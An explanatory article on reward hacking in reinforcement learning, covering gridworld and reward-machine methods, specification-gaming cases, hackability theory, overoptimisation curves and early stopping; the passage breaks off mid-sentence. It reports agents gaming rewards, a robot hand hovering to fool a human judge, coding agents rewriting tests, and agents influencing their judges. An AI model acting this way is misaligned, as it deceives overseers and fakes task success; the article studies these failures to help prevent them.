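# Reward hacking when an agent can read its reward function or choose its own reward queries

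## What an agent can know about its reward, and what it can do to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Reward hacking occurs when the agent collects plenty of reward but does the job its designers intended worse or not at all. Most agents learn about their reward only by acting and observing the number they receive. Some designs also let an agent read the code that computes its reward, choose which of its behaviours a person looks at, or write and mark its own exercises. Such access can change how fast the agent learns and which kinds of reward hacking are possible.

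### The office gridworld

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) trains agents to fetch coffee in a toy building called the office gridworld. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with a 9 by 12 grid. Two squares hold coffee, six hold decorations, one is the office, one is the mail point, and four, marked A, B, C and D, are for other tasks. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It picks up a coffee by stepping on a coffee square and delivers it by stepping on the office square. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the attempt. The reward is 1 for delivering a coffee with every decoration intact and 0 for everything else. Researchers still test new methods in this gridworld. For example, *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*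 (2026) uses a variant that gives a larger reward for a faster delivery.

The agent's *state* is its situation at a given moment. Here the state must include both the square the agent is on and whether it is carrying coffee, because reaching the office gives a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without. The four moves are the agent's *actions*. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

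The agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery that takes four moves: left onto the coffee, back right, down, and down again into the office, where the agent receives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9³, or 0.729, compared with about 0.39 for a delivery that takes ten moves. The best policy therefore takes the shorter route, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

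Many agents find a good policy by keeping a table of estimates. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, stores for each state *s* and action *a* a number *q(s, a)*, its current guess at the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After a move that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, it corrects the guess:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\right]$$

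The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Before its first delivery, the agent can make hundreds of moves without changing any entry in the table. The first delivery raises the estimate for the final step from 0 to 0.5, and the next delivery along the same route raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.225. Information about the reward moves back only one square per trip, which is slow even in a building of 108 squares, so designers look for ways to tell the agent more.

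### Where the number comes from

Someone has to program an agent's reward, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, so the agent does not perceive it the way it perceives a wall. Sometimes an engineer writes a reward function, as in the gridworld. When a task makes that difficult, a person can watch the agent's behaviour and judge it, since recognising a good result is often easier than writing down what makes it good. People are slow judges, so designers commonly train a *reward model* to predict the reward that people would give, and the agent learns from those predictions. For large language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards that come from human preferences, from AI judges, and from automatic checks such as unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer).

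All of these are stand-ins for the *true reward*, the score that would measure what the designer wants. The true reward is usually not available to the agent. The *proxy reward* is the score the agent trains on. In the gridworld, the two agree as long as the programmer includes the condition about decorations. Without that condition, a route over a potted plant earns the full reward of 1.

Real mistakes in reward functions are about that small. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats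 and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The other case is a simulated robot arm that Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried to train to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack did not work, because random movement almost never produces one. So they also rewarded earlier steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres off the table, compared with 1 for the stack. At one stage, their grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which an arm can raise by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up. In another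 failed attempt, the arm did not stack the bricks at all, because stacking ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues added the intermediate payments purely to make learning faster. The payments did that, and they also changed which behaviour paid best.

### Hacking, gaming and tampering

Writers use the terms for these failures loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering, among others, as synonyms for reward hacking or closely related terms. The differences matter when agents have different kinds of access, because an agent that cannot reach the system that computes its reward can still exploit a badly written reward.

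*Specification gaming* is the broadest term. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies a classmate's homework to get the mark. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited a fault in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

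*Reward hacking* is the part of this class that concerns reward: an agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the risk of it into mathematics. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

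$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. A proxy can therefore be incomplete and still safe to optimise, at least in a house this simple and with a robot that follows a fixed plan.

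Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, so it doesn't determine whether a particular agent has hacked its reward. *Correlated Proxies (2024)* proposes a test for that. It compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and counts the result as reward hacking if the true reward has fallen below the base policy's. The result therefore depends on the choice of base policy. The circling boat is plainly a hack compared with a human racer, but it may have lost no true reward compared with an untrained boat that also never finishes. The wording "lowers, or fails to raise" covers the boat under either comparison, as well as the flipped brick.

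*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides that process into parts an agent might tamper with. These are the implemented reward function, which is normally a computer program, the information about the world that feeds into it, and often a channel through which users correct the function. One of the paper's examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score. The boat did not tamper with its reward, because it exploited the existing scoring rules without changing them.

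*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) treats gaming and tampering as two sources of reward hacking that may need different fixes. A more accurate reward function helps against gaming, while tampering calls for protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. Leike and colleagues considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. That judgement is now dated, since the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists rewriting tests as a typical pattern in AI systems that write code.

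The border between tampering with a reward and exploiting a flawed reward function is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could prohibit it, so an agent that tampers anyway is exploiting an incomplete reward function. Their definition covers both. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. One could call this gaming a poor test or corrupting the judge's information, and the choice of label matters little.

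### Five kinds of access

The boat and the robot arm both hacked their rewards without any information about the reward formula. They only tried actions and received numbers. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require extra access, and the useful way to see what access adds is to compare with an agent that has none.

That agent has *query-only access*. A reward query is one request to a program, a learned model or a person for the reward of some behaviour. With query-only access, the agent learns what reward its behaviour gets but not how that reward is computed. In the gridworld, the agent receives a 0 for stepping on a decoration, just as it does in an empty corridor, and the difference appears only at the end of the attempt.

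An agent has a *readable reward function* when it can see how its reward is computed, like a student who has the marking scheme. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to withhold the function, since in most applications somebody wrote it as code and could show that code to the agent. They write it as a reward machine, a diagram of a task's stages and the reward that applies at each. The diagram for the coffee task shows the agent, before it takes a step, that it must get coffee and then go to the office.

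An agent may also choose which behaviours a person judges. A student who can bring one draft to her weekly tutorial learns most from the draft she is unsure about, but gets the warmest reception for the one she knows her tutor will like. Leike and colleagues want agents to help decide when they need feedback, for instance by asking where their reward predictions are uncertain, because relying on a person to spot every such moment unaided could be too expensive. The judge still decides the answers, but the agent's choice of questions determines what the reward model learns from.

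An agent may also be able to affect the judge's answer, as a student might by flattering the teacher before the marking starts or getting hold of the gradebook. The influence can be much subtler. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose reward is user satisfaction. It can earn that reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both leave users satisfied and earn a high reward, but the nudging does so by altering the users' preferences instead of serving them.

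Finally, an agent may set and grade its own tasks, like a student who studies alone, makes up practice questions and marks the answers. This can be excellent practice, but the questions may become too easy and the marks too generous, with no outsider there to notice. Leike and colleagues propose a milder version, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help a person evaluate agents on harder ones. They note that all these agents might share parameters, or even be copies of one another. The person stays involved but does a smaller and smaller share of the evaluation.

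These kinds of access combine, and a small permission can turn one into another. A coding agent that can open the test file has a readable reward function. If it can also edit that file, it can affect the reward. Wang and colleagues rank reward hacks from exploiting surface features such as length, through faking reasoning and exploiting a judge's blind spots, up to interfering with tools and tests, and they expect more capable models to move up the ranking. Capability surely matters, but even a very capable model can't rewrite tests it has no way to write to, so the permissions designers grant deserve as much attention as the model's abilities.

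In the gridworld, an agent that reads "coffee first, then office" should end up on the same short route as an agent that found it after hundreds of attempts, because reading the reward function doesn't change the best policy. If an agent can get the delivery log to record a coffee that never arrived, the best policy changes and no longer involves coffee. Faster learning can also do harm. If the programmer left the decorations out of the reward function, a faster learner will find the route over the potted plant sooner. Which kinds of access only speed up learning, and which change what the agent is optimising?

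## Why pushing a proxy reward further can lower the true reward

Even an agent with query-only access can lose true reward by collecting more proxy reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the pattern in which a measure stops tracking what its designers care about once somebody optimises it hard enough. In reinforcement learning, the two rewards often rise together for a while before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of the fall.

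### Policies as points

Their explanation starts with the *occupancy measure* of a policy π, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

Here *P* is the probability that an agent following π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. The office gridworld has 108 squares, the agent either has coffee or doesn't, and there are four moves, so the list has 108 × 2 × 4 = 864 entries. If γ = 0.9 and the policy always makes the four-move delivery, the entries for those four moves are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and every other entry is 0.

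A reward function *R* is also a list of 864 numbers, with a 1 wherever a move takes the agent into the office with coffee and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0.729, the return of the four-move delivery. The same holds for any policy and any reward function of this kind:

$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R$$

A policy can be represented as a point in space and a reward function as a vector. Moving the policy in the vector's direction increases return fastest, while moving it at right angles to the vector leaves return unchanged.

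The agent can't reach every point, but the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two achievable points is also achievable. If an agent tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, and some single policy that randomises move by move has the same one. The set has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and each corner belongs to a *deterministic* policy, one that always picks the same action in a given state. The sides exist because the entries in an occupancy measure can't be negative. When a policy reaches a side, at least one entry has dropped to zero, typically because the agent has stopped taking some action altogether.

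### Where the path turns

A two-dimensional example is enough to show what goes wrong. An environment with two states and two actions has a two-dimensional achievable set, although the numbers here are invented. The set has corners at (0,0), (4,0), (2,2) and (0,2). The proxy reward is the vector (1,0), so the proxy return is just the first coordinate. The true reward is the vector (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away from the proxy. Training starts at (0,2).

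Suppose training uses steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path, because those methods also increase the proxy return in small steps. From (0,2), the fastest direction is right, along the top edge. The edge ends at (2,2), and the path then follows the sloping side down to (4,0), where the proxy return is highest.

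| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| (2,2) | 2 | 2.8 |
| (4,0) | 4 | 2.4 |

Along the top edge, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.6 to the true return. On the sloping side, each unit adds about 0.71 to the proxy return and subtracts about 0.14 from the true return. The reward functions don't change at the corner, but every move from (2,2) that increases the proxy return also decreases the true one. Similarly, a student with free evenings can improve her marks by studying more of everything, but once her evenings are full, she can only improve them by dropping material that isn't on the exam.

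A turn doesn't always lower the true return. The true return can fall along a new side only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that side. In the example, the first angle is 53 degrees and the second is 45. If the true reward were (0.8, 0.6), only 37 degrees from the proxy, the true return would rise from 1.2 to 2.8 to 3.2. A larger angle doesn't guarantee a fall, though. A true reward of (0.6, −0.8) is also 53 degrees from the proxy, but on the other side of it, and the true return rises from −1.6 to −0.4 to 2.4.

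The risk grows as training goes on. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the example, it drops from 1 to 0.71. Each later side is closer to perpendicular to the proxy arrow, so a smaller disagreement between the rewards is enough to make the true return fall.

### How often the true reward falls

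Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small environments to find out how common the effect is. These included gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, gridworlds with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and environments in which chance determines where each action leads. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best policy for the proxy.

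The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments. That figure includes even slight falls, and large falls were much rarer than small ones. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce bigger falls, and closer proxies tended to produce later peaks. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards did slightly worse. The number of states made no significant difference, so within the range of sizes tested there is no sign that the problem fades in larger environments.

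The 19.3 percent figure comes from proxies made by blending random numbers. Designers don't make mistakes that way, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that a real project goes wrong. Skalse and colleagues report that when Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand, optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Both rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the proxies.

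### Stopping early

If the trouble starts at a turn, one remedy is to stop there. The designers can't see the true return, but Karwowski and colleagues show that they can still stop in time if they know one thing: an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. The rule is to stop at the first policy π*ᵢ* for which

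$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance in the next step. On the right side, ‖*R*<sub>proxy</sub>‖ is the length of the proxy arrow, ignoring any part that points out of the space in which the achievable set lies. In the example, the arrow has length 1 and the sine of 53 degrees is 0.8, so the right side is 0.8. The top edge gains 1 per unit, so training continues. The sloping side would gain only 0.71, so training stops at (2,2), the best point in the set for the true reward.

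The rule's protection depends on θ. If the designers had set θ to 40 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.64, and training would have continued down the slope. In the worst case, a bound that is too small gives no protection. A bound that is too large is safe but wasteful, and even a correct bound can sacrifice true return, because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle and only one of them is real. With the true reward (0.8, 0.6) and the same bound of 53 degrees, the rule still stops at (2,2), where the true return is 2.8, although 3.2 was available.

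In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. In the environments with random transitions, the mean loss was about 10 percent but the median was close to 0.1 percent, so at least half the runs lost almost nothing while some lost a great deal. In the cliff environments, heavy losses were normal.

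If the proxy is a learned reward model, the designers may be able to estimate θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. If they can evaluate the true reward, for example through expert judgement, they can estimate θ directly, even if that method takes too many resources to use throughout training. They also need the occupancy measure. In a large environment they can approximate it by running the policy many times, which may be slow and give noisy estimates, or by solving an equation that uses the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a less wasteful procedure for designers who can obtain better proxies. When the rule calls for a stop, the designers get a more accurate proxy with a tighter bound and continue training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided the successive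 proxies become arbitrarily accurate. Designers can then also use the stopping rule to decide when more information about the true reward is worth obtaining.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A proxy is safe to optimise along any path if no change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy *unhackable*. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true reward.

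Inside the achievable set, away from its sides, a policy can change slightly in any direction. Unless the two arrows point the same way, some of these changes raise the proxy return and lower the true return. In the example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) increases the proxy return from 1 to 1.5 and decreases the true return from 1.4 to 1.3. The pair is hackable because this move exists, even though steepest ascent would never make it. A true reward of (0.8, 0.6) also forms a hackable pair with the proxy, even though it rises along the whole training path.

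Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, yet the true return fell in fewer than a fifth of the experiments, because hackability covers every possible change of policy, including changes that training didn't make. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can reliably predict the path that training will take, and real agents sometimes jump to unexpected behaviour. Nearly every imperfect proxy is still hackable even if we consider only policies that already do well on it.

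Restricting the agent to a smaller set of policies does help. The cleaning robot whose proxy counted the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, was safe when it followed a fixed plan, because there are only eight such plans and none cleans a room only some of the time. If the robot can randomise, raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward. For example, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time gives an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Giving up the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 60 percent of the time raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.6.

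Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs but their theorem omits: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any two non-constant reward functions rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, so no proxy can be both imperfect and safe. This correction is minor, but the paper also shows, more worryingly, that finite policy sets offer no comparable guarantee when the error is in the agent's model of its environment instead of its reward.

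Even when a safe proxy is guaranteed to exist, the designer still has to find it. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each clean room. With fixed plans, that proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5. To know whether the simplified proxy is safe, the designer needs to know roughly what the rooms are worth, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. The finite case applies to a designer choosing among a dozen finished agents, but not to a neural network that assigns a probability to every action and adjusts those probabilities by tiny amounts throughout training.

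### A language model with three answers

Language models make the same problem easy to see in a single choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to score well on a reward model built from people's comparisons of answers. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, a language model that does nothing but chase the score may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

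$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[r(z)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *r(z)* is the reward model's score for an answer *z*, and π₀ is the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from where they started. The number λ sets the price of moving, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The best policy for a given λ has a simple form:

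$$\pi_\lambda(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) applies this formula to a prompt with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.49 each and the third 0.02. The true reward is the chance that an answer is acceptable, which is 0.9 for the first, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on an irrelevant feature that people's comparisons happened to favour. The reward model weights acceptability at 0.6 and the irrelevant feature at 0.4, so it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer therefore scores highest, by 0.02.

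Gans works out the average acceptability at the start and in the limit as λ approaches zero. Putting the same numbers into the formula for two values of λ in between shows how the model gets from one to the other:

| Optimisation | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
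| λ = 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| λ = 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as λ → 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation helps a lot, because the easiest way to gain proxy reward is to replace the second answer with the first. Once the second answer is almost gone, the only way to gain more is to replace the first answer with the third, which scores 0.02 higher. That difference multiplies the odds of the third answer against the first by only 1.2 at λ = 0.1, but by 55 at λ = 0.005. Average acceptability peaks at about 0.86, near λ = 0.035, and drops below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.008.

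An ordinary check of the reward model would probably not have caught this. The reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability on answers from the starting model, because the bad answer appears only once in fifty samples, but optimisation then makes that answer common. The geometry is the same as before. The possible policies form a triangle with one answer at each corner, and training moves the policy from the middle of one side towards the first answer, then turns it towards the third, which is the bad one. The KL penalty rounds off the turn, but if λ is small enough the policy still ends up at the bad answer's corner.

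### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the people. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers optimised language models against those proxies and checked the results against the gold model. They described the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning the curve is

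$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone by the time *d* is e times as large, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. In these experiments, the KL penalty increased the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. It can still keep a model from moving too far from its starting point.

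The main result since then is that the curve also appears without a separate reward model, in direct alignment methods, which train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold reward. The same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models often win comparisons by writing longer answers rather than better ones, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. GPT-4 only approximates human judgement, so these curves compare one imperfect measure with another.

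It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for it. The paper treats the number of comparisons and the distance from the starting model as separate budgets, and considers how far a given amount of data can justify moving. This framing is sensible because a reward model is unreliable on answers very different from those it was trained on.

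### What access changes in this picture

Access to the reward could matter in three ways. First, it could speed up optimization. An agent that reads its reward function may reach (2,2) sooner and, if nobody stops it there, will also reach (4,0) sooner. Second, access could enlarge the set of achievable policies. For example, giving a coding agent permission to edit its own tests adds a corner to the set with a very high proxy return and a low true return. Third, access could make the proxy depend on what the agent does, for instance because the agent influences the person who judges it. The arrow then moves as the agent's policy changes, so return is no longer the product of an occupancy measure and a fixed list of rewards, and a bound on the angle measured at the start of training may not hold by the end.

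## How an agent uses a reward function it can read

Toro Icarte and colleagues base their case for a readable reward function on what its designers know. Designers often can't tell the agent where its actions will lead, but whoever programmed the reward had some idea of the task's stages and their order. An agent that can only query the function has to work out those ideas again from the reward values.

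A learning algorithm needs the reward function in a form it can calculate with, so that it can work out rewards for situations the agent hasn't met. Source code would not help most agents, because an agent that learns a table of estimates, for example, can't interpret Python. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a usable form, the reward machine. The main methods for using reward machines date from 2018 to 2022, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still build on them.

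### The coffee task as a reward machine

A *reward machine* divides a task into a finite number of stages. (The papers call these the machine's states, which are separate from the environment's states.) It has a set of stages *U*, a starting stage *u*₀, and a set of final stages *F* at which the attempt ends. A transition function δ<sub>u</sub> takes the current stage and the events that just happened, and gives the next stage. A reward function δ<sub>r</sub> gives the reward, which in a *simple* reward machine is a number that depends only on the stage and the events. In the general version, each stage has its own reward function, which can also depend on details of the move, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

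The events come from a *labelling function* *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a detector that takes a move and returns the set of events it caused. In the office gridworld, it returns "coffee" when the agent lands on a coffee square and an empty set when the agent lands on bare floor. The complete machine for the coffee task has two ordinary stages:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀, no coffee | Coffee | *u*₁ | 0 |
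| *u*₀, no coffee | Decoration broken | End | 0 |
| *u*₀, no coffee | Anything else | *u*₀ | 0 |
| *u*₁, has coffee | Office, no decoration broken | End | 1 |
| *u*₁, has coffee | Decoration broken | End | 0 |
| *u*₁, has coffee | Anything else | *u*₁ | 0 |

In the four-move delivery, the agent first moves left onto the coffee square, the detector returns "coffee", and the machine goes from *u*₀ to *u*₁ with a reward of 0. The next two moves, right and down, cause no events, so the machine stays in *u*₁. The last move down causes the event "office", and the machine ends the attempt with a reward of 1. If the agent had walked into the office first, the machine would have stayed in *u*₀, because none of the special rows for that stage lists the office.

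The agent bases its choices on both its square and the machine's stage, so it keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) for each combination of square *s*, stage *u* and action *a*. In the coffee task, this gives the same 864 entries as before, because the stage records whether the agent has coffee. The stage matters more when the environment doesn't record the agent's progress. On a patrol from A to B to C to D, visiting A changes nothing in the building, so the machine's stage has to record the visit.

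A reward that depends only on the latest move needs a reward machine with just one stage. More stages allow sequences, loops, conditions, prohibitions and tasks that the agent can do in either order. Designers don't have to draw the diagram themselves, because programs can translate several formal languages for describing tasks into reward machines. The main limit is that a machine with a fixed number of stages can count only up to some maximum.

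An agent can learn with the machine without exploiting its structure, by running ordinary Q-learning over pairs of squares and stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline. Because the baseline already has the machine's memory, their comparisons measure what an agent gains by also using the machine's transitions and rewards.

### Rewards for steps the agent didn't take

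*Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) uses every real move to learn about every stage. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in *s′*. For each stage *ū*, the algorithm works out the reward *r̄* and next stage *ū′* that would have followed if the machine had been in *ū*, and then updates the matching entry:

$$q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\left[\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',\bar u',a') - q(s,\bar u,a)\right] \quad \text{for every } \bar u \in U$$

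If *ū′* is a final stage, the term with γ is zero. For each real move, the algorithm gets answers to as many reward queries as the machine has stages. The extra answers require no extra moves because they come from the machine.

Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee, with every estimate at zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The baseline records a reward of 0 and changes nothing. CRM also computes that the same move with coffee would have earned 1, so it raises the estimate for entering the office with coffee from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent approaches the office without coffee, CRM raises the with-coffee estimate for the preceding step to 0.225. The agent may therefore learn the way to the office before it first finds coffee.

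These imagined experiences are as good as real ones because the machine's stage doesn't affect where a move leads. A step down takes the agent to the square below whether or not it holds coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent tries every action in every combination of state and stage infinitely often. The standard proof for Q-learning requires each experience to be a fair sample of what follows an action, and the imagined ones meet this requirement. If carrying coffee made the agent slip, a step taken without coffee would be a misleading sample of a step with coffee, and the designer would have to include the coffee in the environment's state.

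CRM needs a learning method that is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one way of behaving from moves the agent made while behaving in another. Q-learning is off-policy. The 2018 method, *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate set of estimates for each stage. When the estimates are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates, so QRM has the same guarantee. With neural networks they differ, because QRM trains one network per stage, while CRM trains a single network that takes the stage as an input.

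Neither method alters the reward, so both leave the best policy unchanged.

### One sub-policy for each transition

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM) breaks the task into smaller ones. It trains a separate sub-policy for each transition in the reward machine, and a higher-level policy chooses which one to follow.

Suppose the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. The machine for this task has four ordinary stages: the agent has neither item, only the coffee, only the mail, or both. Five transitions lead forward, since the agent can fetch the two items in either order before it goes to the office. Each stage also has a transition back to itself, which makes nine transitions, each with its own sub-policy. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the four sub-policies for staying in the same stage, and any that would break a decoration,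 because no good plan would use them.

A sub-policy earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus *r*⁺ when it triggers its own transition, and a penalty *r*⁻ when it triggers a different one. In the gridworld experiments, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0. The sub-policy for fetching coffee gets a reward as soon as the agent has the coffee, well before the agent delivers it. When the machine changes stage, the sub-policy stops and the higher-level policy chooses again. That policy takes the agent's position into account, so it can learn to fetch whichever item is closer. All the sub-policies learn from every move, using the same counterfactual calculation as CRM.

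Dividing the task into subtasks lets HRM learn quickly, but it means HRM isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy. It can settle on a longer route than necessary because each sub-policy takes the fastest way to its own subgoal, regardless of what comes next.

### Intermediate payments that cancel out

Designers can also speed up learning by rewarding the agent for progress, which is called reward shaping. The agent may then get more reward by collecting these intermediate rewards than by finishing the task, as the brick-stacking robot arm showed.

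*Potential-based* shaping avoids the problem by restricting the form of the payments. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For each move from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives an extra

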